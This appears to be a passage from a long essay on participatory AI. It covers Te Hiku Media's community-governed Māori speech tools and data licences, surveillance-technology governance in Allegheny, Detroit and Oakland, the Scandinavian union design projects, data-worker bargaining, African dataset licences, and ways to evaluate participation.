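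The community's main aim was to restore the sound of native speakers, so one part of the test uses only four speakers, all born before 1930. As the software improved on these voices, it got slightly worse on bilingual speech and on younger people who had grown up with the language, which Duncan and colleagues considered acceptable. The software also got steadily worse on FLEURS, and a researcher who needed a good FLEURS score for a paper would have concluded that the project was making the software worse.

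It's not obvious that the community chose correctly, since Duncan and colleagues also say that younger speakers and learners are most likely to use such tools. A company would probably have put those users first. But the choice makes sense for people trying to save a way of speaking, and only they can decide how much convenience to give up for it.

Te Hiku's language specialists can also hold back a new version of the software, and *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where they did. People in the Far North often pronounce *whakarongo* ("to listen") as "hakarongo" but spell it in the standard way. The version they held back had a better error rate than its predecessor but no longer handled this difference between pronunciation and spelling reliably. It turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless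 "haka mua".

The specialists refused to release this version. The engineers suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, since English speakers write an "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of regional speech from the earlier recording campaign and more than 500 hours of artificial bilingual speech, which solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. The rejected version had also begun to confuse two small words, *ko* and *kua*, but the specialists would have accepted that error because the sentences were still grammatical.

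This is an everyday use of the right to stop. People who cared about the dialect could overrule a good score, though nobody proposed abandoning speech recognition.

### Refusal and the guardianship licence

Birhane and colleagues treat refusal as a form of participation. One of their examples is a study of older adults who declined to join a programme meant to reduce their isolation. The programme's designers learned something from these refusals that they could not have learned from a satisfaction survey of those who joined.

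Te Hiku kept its archive off the global platforms, kept the 2018 recordings from companies that might have wanted them, and does not publish its test. Māori speakers argued that if they shared the recordings, firms with no connection to the language would shape its future. They insisted that anything built from the data should mainly benefit Māori. These refusals are an example of data sovereignty, the right of a people to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about or from them.

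Te Hiku put these conditions into what it calls a Kaitiakitanga License, after a Māori word for guardianship. Programmers who want their own software to use its speech tools must accept the version in Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which Kukutai also describes. Its main terms are:

- Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools.
- Users sign a legally binding agreement before they get access.
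- They may not use the tools for surveillance, for tracking people, for mining Māori data, for building collections of Māori-language text or speech, or for anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty.
- Whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the tools.

Te Hiku also explains in the licence why it did not make everything public. Most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so equal access would mainly help those who already have money and computers.

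However, a licence only binds people who sign it. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, according to Kukutai, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori from the web, more than four times what the contest had collected. Te Hiku's staff responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023).

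Those 1,381 hours were about 0.2% of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data. OpenAI could have left them out and lost very little, which suggests that a small language community has a weak bargaining position. Refusal can protect what a community holds privately, but it does not retrieve what is already online.

Refusal protected Te Hiku's archive and let it choose its partners, who include Hawaiian language specialists. It may also have influenced other institutions. In 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ opened its archive for AI development for the first time, letting Te Hiku train its tools on archive recordings. The national audiovisual archive discussed the plan with Māori before the release. Under the parties' terms, nobody would profit from access and Te Hiku would use the recordings only as agreed. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes the Kaitiakitanga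 License the default for Māori cultural content produced with a government lab.

Refusal also has drawbacks. Because Te Hiku keeps its test private, outsiders cannot check the 10% error rate or its comparisons with OpenAI's models. The ban on building Māori-language collections also seems to apply to Māori users, so a tribe that wanted to build one with Te Hiku's tools would need to make an arrangement with Te Hiku. Te Hiku welcomes such requests, but it says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its team is too small to answer them all.

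### Where Māori speech technology stood in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 Māori speakers no longer needed Te Hiku to have AI in their language. *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could write the standard form of te reo Māori fluently, having learned it partly from material that companies took without permission. The case for community-built tools therefore rests more on dialect and ownership than on having a tool at all.

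The same article describes a project that puts both first. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng made a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They recorded one speaker, the translator Ngaringi Katipa, for less than eight hours, though developers usually recommend hundreds. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. When 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives, tried to tell the voice from recordings of her, they were right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

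Keegan did not publish the voice. In May 2026 he was discussing its guardianship with the three iwi to which Katipa belongs.

Māori organisations were also pressing for wider rules. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the data arm of the national tribal leaders' forum published a framework for protecting Māori data in AI and urged government agencies to adopt it. A year later, at a summit workshop covered in Hill's *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026), the technologist Amber Craig argued that data should stay in Māori hands because its value would otherwise leave the community.

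Te Hiku's finances were less secure than its reputation. In 2019 the government awarded it $13 million for its language platform, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The grant covers seven years from 2020, so it will soon end. The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news* reports that in 2026 the national network of Māori radio stations considered going to court over a possible loss of state funding. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, chairs the network.

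### Communities that did not set out to build a model

Te Hiku is unusual among community-led projects because it produced software that many people use. Others have produced money for students, questions for city officials, or evidence against an existing system.

Queer in AI is an organisation run by and for LGBTQ people in the field. Its organisers describe in *Queer In AI* (2023) how they try to work without a fixed hierarchy, starting programmes that members say they need. These include help with the cost of applying to graduate school, workshops at conferences, and campaigns to let transgender authors correct their names on published papers. In 2021 the group stopped accepting sponsorship from Google after the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the company's AI ethics team. This meant giving up money that the group could have spent on its members.

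Many members of Queer in AI are AI researchers, so they are not outsiders in the way that tenants or food pantry clients are. The group changes who gets to work in AI and on what terms, so someone who judged it by the models it had built would miss nearly everything it does.

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which Birhane and colleagues cite as an example of collective exploration, helps people challenge systems that a government already uses or wants to buy. *Toward Situated Interventions for Algorithmic Equity* (Katell and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at the University of Washington developed it with Seattle-area groups, including the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. A city law already required departments to disclose surveillance technology and hear public comments, but residents could not say much about a system if they didn't realise it used an algorithm.

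The toolkit contains a plain definition of AI, a flowchart for deciding whether a technology fits it, a worksheet for breaking a system into parts, and questions to put to officials and vendors. A resident could take it to a hearing about licence-plate cameras and ask how often they misread a plate. The toolkit doesn't give her a vote, though, so officials could answer all her questions and still buy the cameras.

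In a community-led audit, people affected by a system investigate it themselves or direct those who do. Éticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, published a guide to such audits in 2026. It had earlier audited VioGén, software that Spanish police use to estimate whether a woman is in danger of further attacks. Its partner was the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence. Without access to the system's internal data, the auditors interviewed women whom the police had assessed with it and compared their accounts with public records.

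This method finds problems that an engineer with full access could miss, such as a woman filling in the questionnaire while still in shock and not understanding what depended on her answers. It is less suited to estimating how common a problem is, because women who agree to an interview may differ from those who do not. A community's audit can show that a system deserves a proper investigation, but the authorities may still refuse to give access to it.

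### What it costs in time, money and careers

Collective exploration is slow, and Birhane and colleagues think it depends on physical space and meeting in person. Somebody has to book a room, explain the technology, and keep the discussion going when people disagree. At Te Hiku, one person transcribes each recording and a senior language expert checks it. Two or three language specialists then go over each new version of the software with three or four engineers. The government grant is nearly $1.9 million a year, an amount few community groups could hope to get.

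Where there is no grant, volunteers do the work. Queer in AI relies heavily on unpaid organisers, often students or junior researchers, and risks losing them when they burn out or graduate. Participants also have to learn enough about a system to argue about it. Birhane and colleagues warn that this burden can distort people's reasons for taking part.

Academic schedules make this worse. A doctoral student with a conference deadline in four months cannot easily spend three of them finding out what a neighbourhood wants, especially if she might not be able to publish the answer. The delay improved the released version of Te Hiku's software, but a team that had promised results by a fixed date might have shipped "haka mua".

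The benefits, which include confidence, new skills and stronger ties between people, build up gradually and are hard to count. Birhane and colleagues suggest that when a cost-benefit analysis makes such work look wasteful, the analysis may be at fault. That may often be true, but an organiser could use the same argument to excuse a project that achieved nothing. A group can guard against this by writing down at the start what its members hope will be different in a year.

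Paying people for their time is the most direct remedy. Sloane and colleagues argue that organisations that want lasting partnerships must budget for them. In Waikato, a Google grant allowed Keegan to pay Katipa fairly for her recordings, and he says the grant came without conditions or a claim to ownership. Another funder might want something in return. Members may also object to the money itself, as Queer in AI's experience with Google shows.

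### Who speaks for a community

Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power. Invitations never reach everybody and tend to miss people who are poor, short of time or outside the right networks. When an outside team asks for "the community's view", it usually hears from whoever already runs the meetings.

Te Hiku has a better claim to speak for people than most organisations because it answers to five named tribes, but 23 of the 37 speakers in its test are men. The part that mixes te reo Māori with English has ten men and three women, because the best recordings came from community gatherings, where men do most of the public speaking. Suppose everyone in that part spoke for the same length of time, and the software misheard 10% of the men's words and 30% of the women's. The combined error rate would be just under 15%, which would largely hide how badly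 the software served women. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and reporting separate scores for men and women would reveal any such failure.

The test also favours the dialect of the Far North, which leaves open which community the tools are for. *Whakarongo* is "hakarongo", "whakarono" or "whakaroko" in three different tribes' dialects, as 1News' *What is real?* (2025) explains. Keegan wants each iwi to have its own voice instead of one "pan-Māori" voice. He presents this view as support for Te Hiku's work, but it implies that no single organisation can set the agenda for all Māori speakers.

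Katipa's voice poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Under ordinary intellectual property law it belongs to her. Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, and that her role is to protect it for her descendants. The difference doesn't matter in practice as long as she and the three iwi want the same thing. If she wanted the voice withdrawn and they did not, someone would have to decide whose right took priority.

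Smaller groups can also be overlooked within larger ones. Dalton-Reedy (2026), in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, reports that the board responsible for the language wants more Deaf people involved in developing sign-language AI and names Māori Deaf people specifically. A developer who consulted only Deaf organisations or only Māori ones might never hear from Māori Deaf people. The board's chair, Catherine Greenwood, worries about errors in hospitals and courts, where a wrong sign could do serious harm.

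Open agendas and changing roles can keep a few people from running everything. Masakhane, for example, published its meeting agendas, let participants vote on them, and let people move freely between tasks. These measures work best for people who can already attend meetings, so they don't help someone who works night shifts. Rotating roles can also lose knowledge. Te Hiku's specialists can judge its recordings partly because they know the archive and the families of the people in it, knowledge a newcomer could not gain in six months. It would make more sense to rotate who chairs the meetings and controls the budget, and let the specialists stay.

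No arrangement will make a group speak for everyone, so organisers should say exactly whom it speaks for. People can check and dispute a claim such as "Five Far North tribes approved this", but they can't do that with "Māori approved this", which also leaves out everyone who would have said no.

### Whether this kind of participation is still rare

Birhane and colleagues wrote in 2022 that collective exploration was rare because it conflicts with what AI researchers value. A project that may take years and end without a model is unlikely to produce a record score. Delgado and colleagues found that none of 80 published projects let participants rule out AI, which also suggests that collective exploration is rare.

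There are more examples now, especially in language technology. Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk people in Canada have started speech recognition projects inspired by Te Hiku's, and a separate initiative based in Quebec is working on Indigenous languages across North America. The field's standards have also loosened a little. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, published Duncan and colleagues' paper on Te Hiku's test, even though other researchers cannot download the test.

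The work also takes fewer resources than it once did. Te Hiku needed hundreds of hours of speech and its own powerful computers, whereas Keegan and Eng used free software and a few hours of one person's voice. The tasks differed, since a speech recogniser has to work for every speaker and a synthetic voice only has to sound like one. Still, a single tribe could now build a synthetic voice with its own resources.

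But collective exploration is still rare, and cheaper tools remove only some of the reasons. They don't give doctoral students more time, pay volunteers or make universities reward a decision not to build. Most of the newer projects also set out to make a language tool, so they provide little evidence of how often communities get to consider AI and turn it down. Decisions to turn it down seldom lead to a paper, so they may be more common than they appear in the research literature.

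## What it takes to shift power and resources

A community can explore a question freely without gaining any power to decide it. Suppose the tenants' association in the housing example studies the repair figures for a year and asks for two more inspectors instead of a ranking model, but the department has only promised to listen. The department can still buy the model, and it has as much power as it had before the discussion.

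Participation can shift power and resources only if participants have some power that does not depend on the organiser's goodwill. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain why using the idea of domination, which in political philosophy means being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. A benevolent dictator may treat people well for decades, but those people have no guarantee that this will continue. Developers who can exclude participants at any moment, or choose which of their suggestions count, have a milder form of the same power. Maas and Moreno Inglés say that such participation lacks "teeth", however well the developers mean.

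A planner can therefore ask what participants could do if the organiser changed its mind. There are four main possibilities.

| Means | What participants hold | How an organiser can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vote or legal precondition | A step that has to come before the organiser may act | Use an emergency exception, or withhold information from the reviewers |
| Ownership or licensing of data | The right to refuse a use or set its terms | Get similar data elsewhere |
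| Payment and revenue sharing | A claim to money | Pay once, or report no profit |
| Collective bargaining | The ability to withhold work or agreement together | Move the work, or wait until talks fail and then decide alone |

One of these is often not enough. Tenants who owned every photo of their flats still could not hire an inspector.

### Legal preconditions in Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland

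In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) compared three American public systems in which residents had very different legal positions. They read 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and an account of a council hearing. For each document, they noted whether it quoted community members, merely counted them or didn't mention them, and whether it left out objections recorded in other sources.

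Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the child welfare hotline, the tool scores the family's risk of maltreatment. The county later wrote that it had made community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project. But the outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation were mostly professionals, such as caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no mention in the documents of participation by families whose data the tool would use.

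The meetings also kept to narrow questions. Presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held. Researchers who talked to affected families recorded a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county's ethics reviewers did not ask whether poverty should count as a risk at all. They argued that failing to use the most accurate predictor would raise ethical problems of its own.

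County staff had more influence over the results. A separate study cited by Pandey and Saxena found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took up a case. Because workers still made the decisions, they were able to reduce this disparity to 9% by looking at the whole situation and allowing for the model's weaknesses.

In Detroit, residents took part in large numbers but did not stop the police from using facial recognition. The police signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without public input or council approval, and by 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups had opposed it at several council hearings. At the hearing on 29 September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate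 answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council renewed the contract.

The campaign led to an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before police deploy new surveillance technology. But the ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances". The police decide what counts as exigent, and the council approves the exception in closed session. Petty expected the police to avoid the rule by extending one emergency after another.

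After Oakland residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. A later ordinance requires the commission to review any surveillance technology before the council can approve it. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. Allegheny County, by contrast, could have launched its tool without holding a single meeting.

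Pandey and Saxena call Oakland's arrangement a "binding no", but in the wording they quote, the commission has no veto. The council has to consider the commission's recommendation before approving a purchase, but can then approve it against that advice. The commission also consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and it could review little without documents from the city. In a lawsuit, the group Secure Justice contended that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by not giving the commission documents it had asked for.

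### Whether official records filter out refusal

Pandey and Saxena attribute all three cases to what they call the legibility trap. An agency accounts for participation by recording it in categories it chose before anyone spoke. Attendance figures and worries about data security fit those categories, but a demand not to deploy the system doesn't, so the agency either leaves it out or treats it as one more preference to weigh against others. On this view, better record-keeping only filters out the same demands more efficiently, and communities need authority outside the agency before any meeting begins.

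Allegheny fits this account best, because researchers knew families' basic objection, yet it is missing from the county's documents. Detroit fits less well. By Pandey and Saxena's own summary, the record there includes opposition to renewing the contract, which is hard to distinguish from a demand to stop using the technology. The council seems to have heard the demand and outvoted it. Pandey and Saxena's main document on the hearing is also a local radio station's report, so if it includes no councilmember's answer to Petty's point, the journalist may have had limited space. In Oakland, the problem was that officials allegedly broke the rule, which can happen with any law, whatever categories the records use.

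The study's design also limits what it can establish. Three cases chosen for contrast are a good way to develop an idea, but they can't show how common the problem is. Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's partial success to four conditions:

- a power to refuse, written into law in advance
- a review body independent of the agency
- a burden of proof that falls on the agency
- a compliance review every year.

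All four occur together in one city, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. It also relies on documents rather than outcomes. Pandey and Saxena do not report how many purchases Oakland's commission stopped or changed, and the city might have bought mostly the same equipment without the commission.

They say a single case where good co-design made a public agency accountable for an AI system without any outside legal authority would prove them wrong. They found none in the literature they reviewed. It is already safe to draw the narrower conclusion that participation did not oblige officials to do what participants asked in any of the three places.

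### Bargaining power and the UTOPIA project

Early Scandinavian projects had authority outside the organisation because trade unions stood behind them. Pandey and Saxena give the UTOPIA project of the 1980s as the model and credit it with a legal agreement that unions enforced. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, who led UTOPIA, traces the best-known agreements to an earlier project by the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union. A first local agreement followed at the beginning of 1974 and a national one in April 1975. The national agreement required managers to:

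- tell union representatives about new computer systems early enough for them to respond before a decision took effect
- explain the systems in language that non-specialists could understand
- give the representatives all the documentation on hardware and software.

Workers elected "data shop stewards" to use these rights. The right to documents is the one that Oakland's commissioners later had trouble enforcing.

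A railway repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, shows what bargaining can add to participation. In 1974 the state railway announced a planning system that would divide repairs into tiny timed steps, such as fetching two tools, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Managers gave the union at least one seat in every project group. But the groups discussed technical details and never discussed how the shop should plan its work. After two years, the union was unhappy with how little influence and information it had.

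In March 1976 the union set up its own investigation with 14 members and asked researchers to advise it. The group concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides agreed on its design and use. The national union supported this demand, and management accepted it. Repair workers then designed an alternative in which teams planned their own work and everyone learned the whole job.

The union had seats in the project throughout, but it gained influence only when it had its own information and could back a demand to stop. That may not be the full explanation, because Ehn also cites a later evaluation that partly credits a new managing director who largely agreed with the union about how to run the shop.

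Swedish law helped less than unions had hoped. From 1977, employers had to negotiate with unions before making major changes and let them see the documents management relied on, but if the talks failed, the employer could decide alone.

In UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1986, graphic workers and researchers designed their own tools for newspaper layout and image processing instead of reacting to an employer's system. In 1983 they published requirement specifications that set out what workers should demand of any new technology (Lundin, *Designing Democracy*, 2005). Unions used these specifications in collective bargaining and could turn them into an agreement at each newspaper.

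The project also had money that no single newspaper could withdraw. Most of it came from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, a research institute financed by a payroll tax on all employers. The money was enough for research but not for bringing a product to market. The company developing the system ran short of capital and sold the rights to a firm that mainly wanted the image processing.

The results were mixed. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often than those in English-speaking countries, though strong unions could explain this even without UTOPIA. In their 2000 retrospective, *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues say that the projects of the early 1980s contributed to important changes in laws and agreements, but that the work itself hardly became more rewarding. The work did improve later, in the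 direction the unions had wanted, when unions were weaker and top managers supported the change.

In that history, workers' jobs changed least when they had the most influence, which suggests that more power does not directly bring better work. But improvements that depend on managers' support can end when managers change their minds, whereas workers can still enforce an agreement.

Unions also influenced technology without taking part in its design. The Swedish white-collar confederation TCO began certifying computer equipment against environmental standards, and manufacturers wanted its label because it helped them sell. According to Bødker and colleagues, more than 100 million people worldwide were using computers or screens with the label by 2000, mostly without knowing that a union had issued it.

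### What data workers can bargain with

People who label data have less to bargain with than Swedish railway workers did. Many work alone from home or for a contractor in a low-income country, and the AI company that needs the labels can switch to another supplier.

Some workers have started by sharing information. Birhane and colleagues mention Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk support one another and rate the people who post tasks. The ratings help workers avoid people who pay badly, but they can't force those people to negotiate.

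In May 2023, more than 150 people who had done moderation or data work for contractors of companies including Meta and OpenAI met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. The vote was an early step, comparable to the Norwegian union's decision in 1970 to begin its own research, four years before the first agreement.

An agreement with the contractor alone would probably not be enough. The client sets the price and the deadline, so a contractor that promised better pay could lose the work to a cheaper one. Workers would have more protection if the client also signed and the terms applied to whichever contractor it used next.

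### Data licences and a share of the money

A French poster from May 1968, which Birhane and colleagues quote, conjugates "to participate" from "I participate" through "you participate" to "they profit". This is now called extraction, which means taking labour, data or legitimacy from participants without a fair return.

A company can take more from a community than it gives back, even when it pays the people who participate. *Who benefits from “inclusion” in Generative AI?* (2024) gives the example of Thuy, who helps a company make its image generator depict her community accurately. The company pays her once, then puts the improved model behind a paywall. Her neighbours have to pay to use a product that would not have improved without people like her.

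Suppose the housing department pays sixty tenants $100 each to label photos, and its supplier then licenses the finished model to ten other cities for $20,000 a year each. The supplier receives $200,000 a year from the licenses, and the tenants have received $6,000 in total. A share of revenue would change this, depending on how the contract defines it.

| Arrangement | Tenants' total | Each tenant |
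|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | $6,000 once | $100 once |
| Fee plus 5% of licence revenue | $6,000 once and $10,000 a year | $100 once and about $167 a year |
| Fee plus 5% of profit, if the supplier reports none | $6,000 once | $100 once |

Tenants who negotiate a share need a right to inspect the accounts. Even the best such arrangement gives them no say over which cities use the model.

Data licences can provide both money and some control. For *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tried this after paying eight speakers to record ten hours of speech in isiXhosa, a South African language. Anyone may use the recordings for research. Commercial users need a separate licence, which is free for African companies, while others pay a fee. All proceeds must go into producing more data in isiXhosa or, if the contracting parties agree, in another African language.

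Training an existing speech recognition model on the recordings reduced the share of words it got wrong from 35.6% to 31.0%, though the test had only two speakers and 40 minutes of speech.

The financial results are harder to judge, because Rajab and colleagues give a projection rather than any actual income. They expect the dataset to grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year, assuming that monthly licence revenue starts at 1% of the cost of creating the first ten hours and rises by 20% each quarter. On a plain reading, those assumptions produce far less:

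3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16% of the original cost

At the same cost per hour, that would pay for about 1.6 more hours of speech. Adding 883 hours would cost about 88 times the original amount, so the project would need many more paying customers or much cheaper recordings.

It is also unclear how much control the speakers have. Rajab and colleagues write that the licence lets speakers keep ownership of how their language is commercialised, but also that the data's curators remain its stewards. In the extracts they publish from the commercial contract, all proceeds go to one of the two signing parties, which can spend them only on new datasets. The eight speakers get nothing more unless somebody hires them again. The scheme returns money to the language, which is a reasonable aim but not the same as giving these speakers a vote or a royalty.

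The Nwulite Obodo licence, which influenced Esethu, also treats users differently according to where they are. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* lets people in Africa and other developing countries use, change and share a dataset for free, but they must keep any modified version under the same licence and can pass it on only within those countries. Users elsewhere get different terms, including obligations to share benefits.

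Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, treats the licence as an experimental response to the failure of ordinary open licences to deal with unequal power. Masakhane faced this problem when it published its translation data. By 2025, Maseno University in Kenya was using the licence for datasets in Dholuo, the Luo language, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. This shows that an institution will adopt the licence, but it does not yet show that money comes back.

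Licences that depend on geography also have to define who counts as local. Esethu waives the fee for companies headquartered in Africa, which might include a foreign company's subsidiary headquartered in Nairobi. It also waives the fee for companies elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African, which helps Africans abroad. No licence binds a company that gets enough speech from the open web, as Te Hiku Media found.

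*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that communities should own and manage data collectively because people produce it socially. Collective ownership would suit a language, which no individual speaker created, but it would not settle who may sign on the community's behalf, a problem Māori speakers also faced.

### Whether participation is the right way to shift power

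Even researchers who agree that most participation changes little disagree about what would bring more change. Sloane and colleagues doubt that corporate machine learning can produce products that are just, because companies profit from spreading one product across many settings. If they are right, better workshops cannot solve the problem, since a real partnership in each setting would slow growth or reduce profits.

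Maas and Moreno Inglés conclude that ownership has to change. They discuss co-operatives that belong to their workers or users, and a proposal by the political theorist James Muldoon to manage digital assets at the smallest workable level, from local to global. They admit there is no clear roadmap. The hardest thing to own is computing power, which they identify as a key asset of the large AI companies. A patients' co-operative could own its recordings and model but still have to rent computers from Amazon.

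Elmqvist and colleagues also want workers to own the AI tools that support their work, and communities to share in the value of their data. But they concede that transferring data to private companies may sometimes be necessary, because somebody has to pay for the hardware that collects it. Community ownership therefore needs a source of capital, which UTOPIA also lacked.

Johannes Himmelreich disputes the case for participation itself. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he argues that participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions. He accepts that these drawbacks are justified where power is coercive or its effects are pervasive, but argues that AI adds no new coercion; courts and welfare offices, for example, were already coercive before they used it.

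They reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts have adopted it. That is true, but people can't opt out of electricity or banking either, and few would conclude that the public should help design every power station. The reply is a better argument for public control over AI in general than for participation in each system. Himmelreich himself favours a deliberative approach to governing AI, so the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests.

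Birhane and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In a democracy, people have rights and decision-makers have to answer to them, which gives them a stronger position than an invitation to a workshop does. Some decisions, above all those about law enforcement, need the legitimacy that elected institutions give. By this standard, a company could not make police facial recognition legitimate by consulting residents, however well it did so.

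Detroit shows the limits of this answer, because an elected council made the decision there. Pandey and Saxena argue that democratic theory assumes an equal standing that Black residents under surveillance do not have. Tate could reply that the people who attend hearings are not the whole city, and that victims of crime are residents too. The study can't settle this because it didn't measure what Detroit's residents wanted, but it shows that the most affected people and the electorate can want different things.

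Others defend participation with limited influence. Young argues that input from affected communities makes technology more valuable by directing it to problems people actually have. This can be true even if they have no vote, as when 412 Food Rescue's participants designed rules that would have sent more food to poorer areas. But Tech Policy Press warns that involving the public badly is worse than not involving it at all.

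Pandey and Saxena give one reason why a small say might be worse than none. They argue that officials who repeatedly collect testimony and never respond wear down people's ability to act politically. Their main evidence is Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted" after years of organising, which makes the harm believable but does not show how common it is. Whether a small say is better than none probably depends on what people would otherwise do with their time. They lose little if they would have done nothing, but if they would have campaigned for an ordinance, the consultation could keep it from passing.

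### What the law requires

Maas and Moreno Inglés want legislators to make participation compulsory. Since no law could list the right stakeholders for every hospital, they propose that an independent, specially trained person join each design process. That person would suggest whom to invite and check how developers used the input. Participants could contest the result.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is much less demanding. It encourages consultation in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties. Recital 65 says providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" in choosing how to manage risks. Recital 96 says organisations using high-risk systems "could" involve stakeholders in assessing the impact.

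The binding articles impose duties to inform and to assess. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. For many high-risk systems, public bodies must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect. A European agency with a tool like Allegheny's could complete this assessment without talking to any families.

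In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 lists feedback from end users and the public among the minimum practices for federal agencies that use high-impact AI. This goes a little further than the EU's wording, but agencies do not have to do what the public says. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland depend on state and local rules.

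Local governments can create stronger duties themselves. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed a surveillance law like Oakland's. Pandey and Saxena recommend that such laws fund independent reviewers, which would address the weakness of Oakland's volunteer commission. They also want agencies to publish every demand not to deploy a system. That advice is in some tension with their claim that better records don't help, but a published demand would at least be harder to ignore.

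A city can also shift power through its contracts. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes purchasing rules that give the city access for audits and require it to reapprove a system after a set time or a major change. Under a sunset clause, the system stops unless the city renews it, so officials have to justify keeping it. Residents would then have a regular chance to object, though opponents in Detroit had one in 2020 and lost the vote.

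## How to judge whether participation did what it was for

When a city decides whether to renew an AI system, officials and residents need to know what the participation achieved. The evidence they need depends on what the participation was for. Organisers should start collecting it before the work begins, because it is hard to work out later what a team would have built without its participants.

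### Evidence for each aim

If the aim was better performance, the team should compare results with and without the contribution. The housing department could compare a model trained on tenants' severity scores with one trained on office staff's. Both models should learn from the same photos, because more data alone can improve a model. The department should also break the results down by group. Suppose all sixty tenants who scored photos lived in tower blocks. Inspectors find serious problems in 200 of the 1,000 flats they visit, and the department counts how many of those 200 each model ranked among the 400 most urgent.

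| Where the flat is | Flats with serious problems | Caught with office staff's scores | Caught with tenants' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower blocks | 160 | 120 (75%) | 140 (88%) |
| Old houses | 40 | 12 (30%) | 8 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 132 (66%) | 148 (74%) |

The tenants' scores raise the total, but all of the gain is in tower blocks. The result for old houses gets worse, which the department couldn't see from the total alone. Perhaps the labellers had never lived with the kind of damp that old houses get. With only 40 flats in old houses, a difference of four could also be chance, so the department should inspect more of them before it acts.

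If the aim was a better design process, the evidence is a record of which suggestions changed which decisions. The department should write down its planned design before the first meeting, or it may later credit tenants with choices it had already made. The share of suggestions it adopts is a poor measure of tenants' influence. A department that accepts 18 out of 20 suggestions can report 90%, even if those 18 were about the wording of letters and the two it rejected would have changed whose flat gets repaired first.

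Governments often leave no such trail. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined public consultations on AI policy in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 comments. The study looked at whether each government showed that it had used the comments, and found no working feedback loop in any of the three countries. Officials may have used some comments without saying so, but the people who wrote them would have no way to tell.

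Aaronson and Moreno compared the consultations with a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation, which runs from informing people to letting them decide. Even at the second level, consultation, organisers promise to report how public input influenced the decision, so a consultation that leaves no such record falls short of a fairly modest standard.

If the aim was collective exploration, an evaluator should mainly check whether participants set, changed or dropped any goals. The evaluator can learn most of this from a dated list of goals that shows who proposed each one. The list should include the options the group rejected and note whether the group ever considered doing without AI. A group that kept every goal it was given may have agreed with them all, or may never have had a real chance to change them, so the evaluator should read the minutes as well.

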